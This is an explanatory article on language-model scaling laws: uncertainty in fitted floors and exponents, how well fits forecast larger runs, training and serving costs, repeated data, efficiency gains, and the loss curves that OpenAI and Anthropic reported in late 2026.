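From 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP, the two curves never differ by more than about 2 percent. The largest 2020 runs used roughly 10^21 FLOP. At 10^26, the gap is almost half a nat. The two studies used different text and different tokens, so the close match in the first four rows is partly luck. The shapes of the curves are more instructive, because over a thousandfold range of compute, a curve with a small exponent and no floor is hard to distinguish from one with a floor and exponents about three times as large.

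Even with a floor in the formula, the result is uncertain because the floor's value is uncertain. Zhao points out that a floored law becomes a straight line on logarithmic axes only after the researcher subtracts the floor, and that "an error in the floor can distort exponent estimates". For the losses of 2.044 and 1.852 in the first table, subtracting the correct floor of 1.69 gives an exponent of 0.34, while subtracting 1.60 gives 0.25 and subtracting 1.78 gives 0.57. An error of 0.09 nats therefore changes the estimated share of the reducible loss that a tenfold increase removes from 54 percent to 43 percent if the floor is too low, or to 73 percent if it is too high.

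In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how large this ambiguity can be. They call it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They generated artificial training results, fitted a floored power law with three constants, and used an algorithm that can prove how close a fit is to the best possible one. Two fits scored within 1 percent of the best achievable score, but at 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

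Mlodozeniec and Frei then used the standard method to fit the five-constant formula to four sets of real training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs behind Meta's Llama 3. For each set, they looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. The most optimistic and most pessimistic of these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a target loss. Part of this spread comes from the standard method's poor search, which gave scores between 2 and 180 percent worse than the best possible. But the search for extreme fits was incomplete, so the true spread among fits of that quality could only be wider.

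Errors in compute by factors like 74.6 correspond to much smaller errors in predicted loss, because the curve is almost flat near the floor. In the Chinchilla formula for compute, going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP lowers the loss by only 0.07 nats. A forecast that is off by 3.5 percent in loss is therefore off by a factor of ten in the compute needed to reach a given loss. A developer can tolerate much of this ambiguity when predicting the next model's loss, but not when estimating how much compute a target loss requires.

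### Tests on models outside the fit

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula's forecasts for larger models. They began with data that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed. When they fitted the formula to all the runs they used, it matched them well, including the largest. They then fitted it only to runs that used less compute and predicted the ones that used more. The largest run they predicted used 50 times as much compute as the largest run they fitted. These predictions were clearly worse, and they got worse still as the gap widened.

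They repeated the test on their own models and compared the formula with a new one. Their "noisy quadratic system" treats training as a series of steps toward the bottom of a valley, with random noise in each step. It has a floor, a term for the directions that a model of a given size cannot learn, a term for the distance still to go and a term for the noise. The first three correspond roughly to the three terms of the Chinchilla formula. The Chinchilla formula has no noise term, so it ignores batch size. The table gives the average prediction error, as a Huber loss in units of 0.00001, on the runs used for fitting and on the larger runs held back.

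| Models | Compute gap | Chinchilla formula: fitted runs | Chinchilla formula: held-back runs | Noisy quadratic: fitted runs | Noisy quadratic: held-back runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama type | 6 times | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Pythia type | 64 times | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Pythia type | 1,024 times | 0.8 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The Chinchilla formula fits the small runs better in every row but predicts the large ones worse. If Li and Maddison used the standard threshold in the Huber formula, an error of 9.0 means predictions missed by about 9 percent of the loss on average, compared with less than 1 percent on the fitted runs. On the Pythia-type models, the two formulas predicted about equally well up to a 20-fold gap, but the Chinchilla formula became much worse from about 100-fold.

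These experiments were very small by current standards. The largest run used 6 × 10^19 FLOP, and the Pythia-type models had a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens. The results show that a close fit is poor evidence of a good forecast, but the 20-fold limit may not apply to other models.

One forecast for a large model did much better. Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, registered a prediction of the final loss for its largest Delphi model before the result was known. The model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, using 10^23 FLOP. According to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page describing one of the smaller models, the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2 percent of the final loss, an error of a few thousandths of a nat.

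Marin's task was easier in one respect, because it predicted a single run with a well-chosen balance of size and data. Li and Maddison scored predictions for many model sizes at each compute budget, including poorly balanced ones. Marin also registered its forecast in advance, so it couldn't choose a fit afterwards to match the result. Still, the Delphi runs are among the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely diverging fits. One fit can forecast well even when others that match the small runs equally well would have forecast badly, and a developer can't learn from a single success how to pick the right fit next time.

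In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested how much the fitted constants depend on accurate parameter counts. The model sizes listed in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15.2 percent from those calculated from the models' designs. They refitted the formula with each of three possible counts, which did not meaningfully change any of the five constants, and then distorted the counts on purpose.

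Multiplying every parameter count by the same number does little harm, because A changes to compensate and α stays the same. Adding the same number of parameters to every model does more harm, because it changes the small models' counts by a much larger proportion than the large models' counts, which bends the line. When Schaeffer and colleagues added or subtracted up to about 40 million parameters, E ranged from 1.565 to 1.897 and α from 0.199 to 0.481. At those extremes of α, a tenfold increase in size would remove 37 percent or 67 percent of the model-size term.

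Such errors can arise in practice from the choice of whether to count embedding parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues left out. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a reanalysis in which counting them raised the exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366. They conclude overall that the Chinchilla results are robust, and they make a good case for the recommended balance of data and model size. But they did not test how well the results predict the loss of larger models, so their conclusion doesn't conflict with Li and Maddison's results.

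### What is known about the floor

For the text and tokens in the Chinchilla experiments, the floor is probably between 1.6 and 1.9 nats per token. The published value is 1.69, and the refit gives 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. That standard error understates the real uncertainty because it was calculated assuming the formula is correct and without the five outlier runs. With those runs included, Besiroglu and colleagues got 1.89, more than two standard errors higher. The best supported of these figures is 1.82, because it comes from a fit that ran to completion and matches the reconstructed runs much better than the published constants do.

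All of these values are lower than any loss in the data. The color scale in the Chinchilla figure stops at 2.00 nats, so every estimate of E depends on how the curve continues past the best model in the study. Any part of the loss that falls too slowly for the experiments to detect is counted in E, even if much larger models could remove it. Kaplan and colleagues' tentative figure of 1.7 nats is close to the published floor, but it is for different text and a different vocabulary, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

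It is also uncertain whether E is a property of text. Hoffmann and colleagues identified it with the entropy of text. Li and Maddison more cautiously define their floor as the best loss that the family of models can achieve, which equals the entropy only if some model in the family can represent the true probabilities. If none can, a different design might get below a floor fitted to Transformers. A floor fitted to one kind of text also does not apply to another, so neither 1.69 nor 1.82 shows how close OpenAI's models are to the floor for the company's own code.

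## What a tenfold larger model costs

Making a language model ten times larger multiplies its training compute by at least ten, and by closer to a hundred if the developer also adds enough text to make good use of the extra parameters. This is because training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares choosing a model's size and amount of training data to taking a photograph. Model size is like the aperture, and training data is like the exposure time. A good picture can come from a wide aperture, a long exposure, or both, but a larger model and more training data each require more compute.

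Under the published Chinchilla formula, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.443 nats, of which 0.162 comes from its limited size and 0.281 from its limited data. The table shows how the loss changes when the model grows to 100 billion parameters and is trained on three different amounts of text.

| Choice of text for the larger model | Training tokens | Compute multiplied by | Reducible loss (nats) | Share of reducible loss removed |
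|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | 200 billion | 10 | 0.355 | 20% |
| Kaplan's split | 470 billion | 23 | 0.296 | 33% |
| Chinchilla's split | 2 trillion | 100 | 0.222 | 50% |

With the same training text, the data term makes up 79 percent of the reducible loss at 100 billion parameters, and another tenfold increase in model size would remove only 11 percent of that loss.

The multipliers of 23 and 100 come from two estimates of how best to split compute between parameters and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so a tenfold larger model needs 10^(1/0.73), or about 23, times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each as about C^0.50, so a tenfold larger model needs about 10^2, or 100, times the compute.

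### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and training text in three ways. In the most direct, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and spent each one on models of many sizes, training the smaller models on more text. For each budget, they plotted final loss against model size and took the lowest point of the curve as the best size. By this method, the best size grew as compute to the power 0.49. The exponent was 0.50 when they traced the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, and 0.46 when they used the fitted formula. A tenfold larger model takes 100 times the compute if the exponent is 0.50, and about 150 times if it is 0.46.

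DeepMind then tested the result by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but trained on more than four times its 300 billion tokens. It scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, more than 7 points above Gopher.

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run, even when they measured only a short part of the run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by recreating the 2020 setup and correcting it one step at a time. The table gives their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text.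 The last column converts each exponent into the compute needed for a tenfold larger model.

| Training setup | Exponent for the best model size | Compute for a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the 2020 setup | 0.835 | 16 times |
| Also counting the last layer's operations | 0.706 | 26 times |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 46 times |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 | 56 times |
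| Tuning batch size, learning rate and optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.497 | 103 times |

The warmup is the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate climbs from zero. In the 2020 setup it lasted so long that small models needed extra text just to get through it, which made large models look thriftier with data than they were. The learning-rate schedule, Hoffmann and colleagues' suspect, made little difference. (The starting exponent is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw figure was 0.88, before they corrected for batch size.)

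In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) attribute most of the discrepancy to how parameters were counted. The embedding parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but very little of a large one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes in the 2020 study, counted parameters as that study did, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They were explaining the corrected figure of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues were explaining the raw one, so their accounts differ in emphasis, but both support scaling model size and data equally.

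It is less certain how far equal scaling extends. *Skaling* (2026) adds one constant to the Chinchilla formula, an exponent applied to the sum of the model-size and data terms. As compute grows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters under this formula moves away from Chinchilla's, and at frontier scale the two ratios differ by a factor of 100. For a fixed amount of compute, the best model sizes under the two formulas therefore differ by a factor of ten.

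### The exponent for compute

When a developer splits compute well, one exponent describes the whole return. The task is to minimize A/N^α + B/D^β while keeping 6ND equal to C. Substituting D = C/6N, differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero gives

αA / N^α = βB / D^β

At the best split, the model-size term and the data term therefore keep a fixed ratio to each other, and both shrink at the same rate as compute grows. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives

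N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Both terms are then proportional to C^(−γ), where

γ = αβ / (α + β)

With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, γ is 0.154, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 1 − 10^(−0.154), or 30 percent. The corrected constants give a γ of 0.178 and a reduction of 34 percent. Liu's theory, which starts from the structure of the network instead of a fitted curve, gives a γ of 1/6 and a reduction of 32 percent.

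γ is always smaller than both α and β, because compute has to pay for growth in two inputs at once. Tenfold compute pays for only about three times the parameters and three times the text.

The 2020 exponent of 0.050 is lower partly because it applies to the total loss, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) points out in a survey of published exponents. According to Pearce and Song, it is also lower because the 2020 study used small models and left embeddings out of the parameter count.

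### The price of a nat

Each tenfold increase in compute requires ten times as much additional compute as the previous one and reduces loss by less. Under the 2020 law, each gain in nats is 89 percent of the previous one, so the compute needed per nat rises by a factor of 10/0.89, or about 11. Under the Chinchilla formula, each gain is 70 percent of the previous one, and the compute per nat rises 14-fold, or 15-fold with the corrected constants. In general the factor is 10^(1+γ), so compute per nat would rise about tenfold even if γ were close to zero.

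Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates the dollar cost of training by dividing the training compute by the number of operations a chip actually performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly price. Its calculation uses a peak chip speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed and a chip costs $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. The next table applies that rate to the published Chinchilla formula, with the best split of compute at each step.

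| Increase in training compute (FLOP) | Fall in loss (nats) | Added cost ($ million) | Average cost of 0.01 nats ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^24 | 0.094 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 0.066 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 0.046 | 126 | 27 |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | 0.032 | 1,260 | 390 |

These figures cover only the final training run, not salaries, failed runs or preliminary experiments. They are also based on 2022 training methods, and better algorithms and data have since made a given loss much cheaper to reach.

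Chips are also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), compute for frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At those rates, a tenfold increase in compute takes about 17 months and costs six times as much. Under the Chinchilla formula, the price of reducing loss by one nat therefore rises about ninefold with each tenfold increase for a developer that scales at this pace, compared with 14-fold for one that buys the whole increase at today's prices.

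### Compute and costs in 2026

In 2020 the cloud company Lambda estimated that training GPT-3 would cost more than $4.6 million, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later put the cost of GPT-4 at more than $100 million, as Fortune (2024) reported. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates of hardware and energy costs up to July 2026. The highest estimate for a single run is in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

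The largest training run with publicly known compute is probably that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed it as the record in September 2026, but developers rarely publish their compute figures and may well have exceeded it. At the rate assumed above, that compute would cost about $700 million, which is consistent with Poleg's chart.

A model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter would have about 2 trillion parameters and train on 41 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger, at the same ratio, would have 20 trillion parameters and need 410 trillion tokens and 5 × 10^28 FLOP. It would cost about $70 billion at today's prices, or perhaps $25 billion if the developer waited almost three years for the trend to reach that scale. For comparison, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the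 third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Text may be harder to find than money, because the larger model would need more than the estimated stock of high-quality text. Longterm Wiki, summarizing Epoch AI's research, puts that stock at about 300 trillion tokens and says developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

### Training on the same text again

A developer that is short of text can train on it more than once. Each complete pass is called an epoch. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how much the extra passes help. The loss of an 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens was only 0.5 percent higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion tokens.

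They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs count as 3.7 epochs of new text and 16 epochs count as about 10.5. However many passes the developer makes, the total never counts as more than 16. (They fitted a similar limit for models that are too large for their data.)

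Under that formula extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Real models do get worse if they see the same text too often, because they overfit: they learn accidents of the training text that don't carry over to new text. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens as new ones and add a separate penalty to the loss. In its simplest form the penalty is

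P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. A tenfold larger model that makes the same number of passes through the same text pays ten times the penalty.

Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting slightly more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters, but Lovelace and colleagues found that beyond some point a larger model with fewer epochs does better. Lovelace's group tested this by training the model that was optimal under each group's scaling law, with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP.

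| Law followed | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, treating repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The first and last rows differ by 0.14 nats, a large gap for models trained with the same compute on the same text. This is good evidence for the newer law at the small model sizes tested.

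In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by comparing each run with single-epoch runs of the same model. A token in the second epoch was worth 87 to 102 percent of a new one. On average, repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones after about five epochs at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten at 300. On a fixed body of text, the best number of epochs dropped from about 15 for a 127-million-parameter model to 4 for a 2-billion-parameter model, but it barely changed when the text grew along with the model. Earlier studies seemed to disagree about whether repetition hurts large models partly because they often held different things constant.

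The hypothetical model with 20 trillion parameters would need 410 trillion tokens, which is only 1.4 passes through the estimated stock of text. That much repetition would do very little harm by any of these measurements. But developers filter their text heavily. If only a quarter of the stock were good enough, the model would need more than five passes.

Repeating data also matters more at larger scales. Chai and Xiong's penalty depends almost entirely on (R/U) × N, where R is again the number of repeat passes. For a given number of epochs and tokens per parameter, it therefore stays about the same in nats as models grow, while the gain from each tenfold increase in compute shrinks. The 0.5 percent penalty that Muennighoff and colleagues measured for four epochs is roughly 0.01 nats. Under the Chinchilla formula, going from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP gains 0.13 nats, so a penalty of 0.01 hardly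 matters. Going from 5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 gains only 0.025 nats, and the same penalty would cancel about 40 percent of that. This is a long extrapolation, since neither study trained a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

Better training settings, such as stronger weight decay, can reduce the penalty. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly toward zero at each update, which discourages overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues found that making it ten times stronger than usual cut the penalty by about 70 percent. In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues found that the best weight decay for a fixed body of text was 30 times the standard value. With well-chosen settings, their models' loss kept falling as a power law in the number of parameters on the same text.

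### Serving costs and smaller models

Training is a one-time expense, but a developer pays to run the model every time someone uses it. Processing or generating one token takes about 2N operations, so a tenfold larger model costs about ten times as much to serve. If T is the number of tokens it handles over its lifetime, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

Serving a model takes more compute than training it once the model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as it did in training. The best split of training compute between model size and data ignores the compute used for serving, which can be an expensive omission for a popular model.

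With the corrected constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla, with 35 billion parameters, could reach the same loss by training on about 3.6 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training would take 30 percent more compute, but serving each token would take half as much, so the smaller model would use less compute overall after serving about 2.5 trillion tokens. A model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters, however, couldn't reach that loss with any amount of training text.

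Developers have gone far in this direction. AIMultiple puts Meta's Llama 3 8B at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, nearly a hundred times Chinchilla's ratio. The cost of serving models explains why. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI earned $6 billion in revenue and spent $4 billion on the compute to serve its models from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship.

A shortage of text favors larger models, because smaller ones need more tokens to reach a given loss. A developer that has run out of new text has to repeat what it has or accept a larger model that costs more to run.

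### Total and active parameters

These calculations assume a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides some of its layers into many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. It therefore has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number used for each token.

In a mixture-of-experts model, training compute depends on the number of parameters active for each token, while memory depends on the total number. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, one-twentieth of what a dense model with a trillion parameters would need. The developer could add experts until the total reached 10 trillion parameters without adding much compute, but holding the model would take ten times the memory.

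Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model helps, but a tenfold increase in its total parameters improves it less than a tenfold increase improves a dense model. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues cited evidence that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models shrinks as models grow, but cautioned that the study behind it had used a fixed amount of text and might have understated the benefit. Neither the total nor the active parameter count can simply replace N in a law fitted to dense models. A "tenfold larger" model may have taken about as much compute to train as its predecessor, if only the total grew, or a hundred times as much, if the active parameters and the text both grew tenfold.

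## Efficiency gains and the loss record from 2022 to 2026

A scaling law compares models of different sizes trained by the same method. But developers keep improving the method with better text, network designs and training settings, so the same compute gets them a lower loss each year. A company's newest model may be larger than its predecessor, better trained, or both, and readers can't tell which from the published loss alone.

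### Three ways to lower the loss

The simplest way to lower the loss is to use more compute. Under the 2020 law for compute, L = (C_c / C)^α with α = 0.050, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 11 percent.

A developer can also shift the curve by finding a method that reaches the same loss with less compute. If the new method does with C what the old one needed m times as much compute to do, then

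L = (C_c / mC)^α = m^−α × (C_c / C)^α

The factor m^−α is a constant, so on logarithmic axes the line moves down but keeps its slope. A method with m = 10 lowers the loss by 11 percent at every scale, as ten times the compute would. This gain comes only once, and the next tenfold increase in compute still lowers the remaining loss by 11 percent.

The product mC is called effective compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a method four times as efficient as the standard one has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure is meaningful only if the older method is stated, because m compares two methods.

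A better method might also steepen the curve by raising α. Suppose a new method has an exponent of 0.060 instead of 0.050, and the two methods perform equally well at 10^20 FLOP. With the new method, each tenfold increase in compute removes 13 percent of the loss. The efficiency gain also grows with scale. To match the new method at 10^21 FLOP, the old one needs 1.6 times as much compute, rising to 4 times at 10^23 and 16 times at 10^26.

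Shifting the curve lets a model reach a given loss with less compute, but each further tenfold increase in scale still removes the same fraction of the loss. Steepening the curve increases that fraction.

### How fast efficiency has grown

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured both kinds of improvement that go into m, better text and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took one openly published training recipe and one public collection of text, and trained models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from that of GPT-2 to that of OLMo 2, an open model with several newer features, including its optimizer, normalization and activation function. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked and upvoted. The newest came from much broader scrapes of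 the web, and its makers trained a classifier to pick out the text that would help a model most.

Patel and Han compared their models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare losses because the models were trained on different datasets, and a model has a lower loss on text that resembles its training data. With 10^19 FLOP of training compute, six years of improvements in data had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and six years of improvements in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times.

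The gains from the recipe and from the text hardly depended on each other. A sum of separate contributions from each explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

That rate comes from very small runs of 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of 10^26. Patel and Han suspect that the data gain is smaller for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model must make many passes over it. They think their figure for models probably understates the gains from model research, because much of that research made large training runs possible by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, benefits that barely register in an experiment at 10^19 FLOP.

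Training compute has grown faster than efficiency. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, estimates that training compute for notable models has grown roughly 4.3-fold a year since 2010. Multiplying this by the 1.9-fold annual efficiency gain gives growth in effective compute of about eightfold a year. This figure is rough, partly because about half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate.

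Even eightfold annual growth in effective compute has to continue for the loss to keep falling at a steady rate. Under the Chinchilla formula, with its exponent of 0.154 for compute, each halving of the reducible loss takes about 90 times the effective compute, or six and a half doublings. At eightfold a year, that takes a little over two years. If developers could no longer afford to increase actual compute, all of the growth would have to come from efficiency, and at 1.9-fold a year each halving would take about seven years.

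Spending can't multiply indefinitely, so continued scaling eventually depends on researchers repeatedly doubling efficiency. A scaling law doesn't guarantee that they can. One reason for doubt, according to Patel and Han, is that new text isn't appearing on the web fast enough to matter, and developers can improve a fixed collection only so much by filtering it. Synthetic data, meaning text that models generate for training, might get around this, but Patel and Han didn't test it in their experiment.

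### Does efficiency change only the constant?

An efficiency gain that saves the same share of operations at every scale is a shift, meaning that it changes the constant in the scaling law but not the exponent. Not all gains work this way, so better methods may also change the exponent.

Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute to Chinchilla's roughly doubles the long-run exponent for the reducible loss, because the part of the loss due to limited data eventually dominates and shrinks faster under Chinchilla's split. Under the 2020 split, model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, so the number of training tokens grows only as C^0.27. In the published Chinchilla formula, the data term then shrinks as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^−0.076, compared with C^−0.154 under the best split.

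The table shows what the correction is worth if the two splits agree at 10^19 FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss under the 2020 split, compared with the best split | Compute that the best split saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | Equal | None |
| 10^21 | 8% higher | 1.6 times |
| 10^23 | 31% higher | 6 times |
| 10^25 | 73% higher | 36 times |

Comparing the two splits at 10^19 FLOP would have shown no gain. The exact numbers depend on extrapolating the formula, but the multiplier for this kind of improvement clearly depends on compute. The multipliers of 12.0 and 3.7 likewise apply to 10^19 FLOP and might be quite different at 10^26. If Patel and Han are right about large models, the data multiplier shrinks with scale while the model multiplier grows.

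So better methods can change the exponent, not just the constant. But a developer can correct the split only once, and the exponent then stays at its new value until somebody finds another improvement that steepens the curve. One clear case doesn't establish that researchers can keep finding such improvements.

### OpenAI's losses

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published losses for OpenAI's base models, measured on the company's own code. Base models are the versions after pretraining and before post-training. The table gives some of the values. The later ones are as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 that also covers Anthropic's figures. The last column converts each loss into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token.

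| Model | Year | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The loss changed very little for most of this period. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. The one clear exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger. The loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3, in 2026.

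Cotra, Denain and their colleague Tom Cunningham, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date. They left out the internal model, which has no release date. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 nats would take four and a half years at the earlier rate and less than eight months at the later one.

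The factor of 7.1 is less precise than it looks, because the fit estimates two slopes, a level and the date of the break from about a dozen points, only a few of which come after the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's updated text gives a range of about 4 to 10 times, depending on how one fits the trend; even the low end of that range is a large change.

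### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic replied on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss values from its first Claude model onward in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. 机器之心 lists these values.

| Date | Released models | Loss | Unreleased internal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
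| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.295 | – |
| June 2024 to February 2025 | Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | – |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 0.250 | – |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | – |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| Autumn 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | – |
| November 2026 | – | – | 0.225 |

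OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, so Anthropic's losses near 0.3 and OpenAI's near 0.9 don't show that Anthropic's models are better. Relative changes are a little more informative. From the first model in each table to the last, OpenAI's loss fell by 26 percent and Anthropic's by 28 percent, over about the same length of time. Even this comparison is loose, because the lowest possible loss may be very different for the two kinds of text.

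OpenAI's loss was nearly flat for three years and then dropped, while Anthropic's fell in steps. The values for released models only weakly support 机器之心's description of Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downward in 2026. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by 0.017 a year from Mythos Preview to Opus 5.5. These rates are sensitive to the choice of endpoints, since starting the last period with Fable 5 in June instead of Mythos Preview in April raises its rate to 0.028. Fable 5.2's loss was another 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's, so the decline may have sped up in the autumn.

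The evidence for an acceleration at Anthropic comes mostly from the internal models, whose loss fell by 0.013 in three months, a rate of about 0.05 a year. Three data points over three months are weak evidence of a trend. According to Techkoll, METR similarly found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was flat.

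### Claude models below 10^26 FLOP

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, another lead author of the 2020 study, said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that many took considerably less. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, not just more compute. In another comment, relayed in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he clarified that the figures include post-training.

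The highest training compute estimate in Epoch AI's database is now about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, the previous record.

Vladimir Nesov, replying in the backslashN thread, noted that McCandlish's statement about "most" models could exclude the Mythos and Fable models, Anthropic's largest, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Nesov, an outsider, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods Anthropic developed later are worth about three times the compute. If so, the company could now train a model as good as Fable 5 with about 10^26 FLOP.

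Kaplan goes further than McCandlish and argues, according to 机器之心's summary, that algorithms have improved so quickly that a model's training compute is now a much poorer guide to its ability than its loss is. He says a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single training run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning use a lot of it. A low figure for one training run therefore doesn't mean that the research behind it used little compute.

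If the frontier models are among those below 10^26 FLOP, Anthropic has been lowering its loss largely by shifting or steepening the curve. The statement doesn't show whether the curve shifted or steepened, because it gives an upper limit on compute for a group of models instead of a figure for each one.

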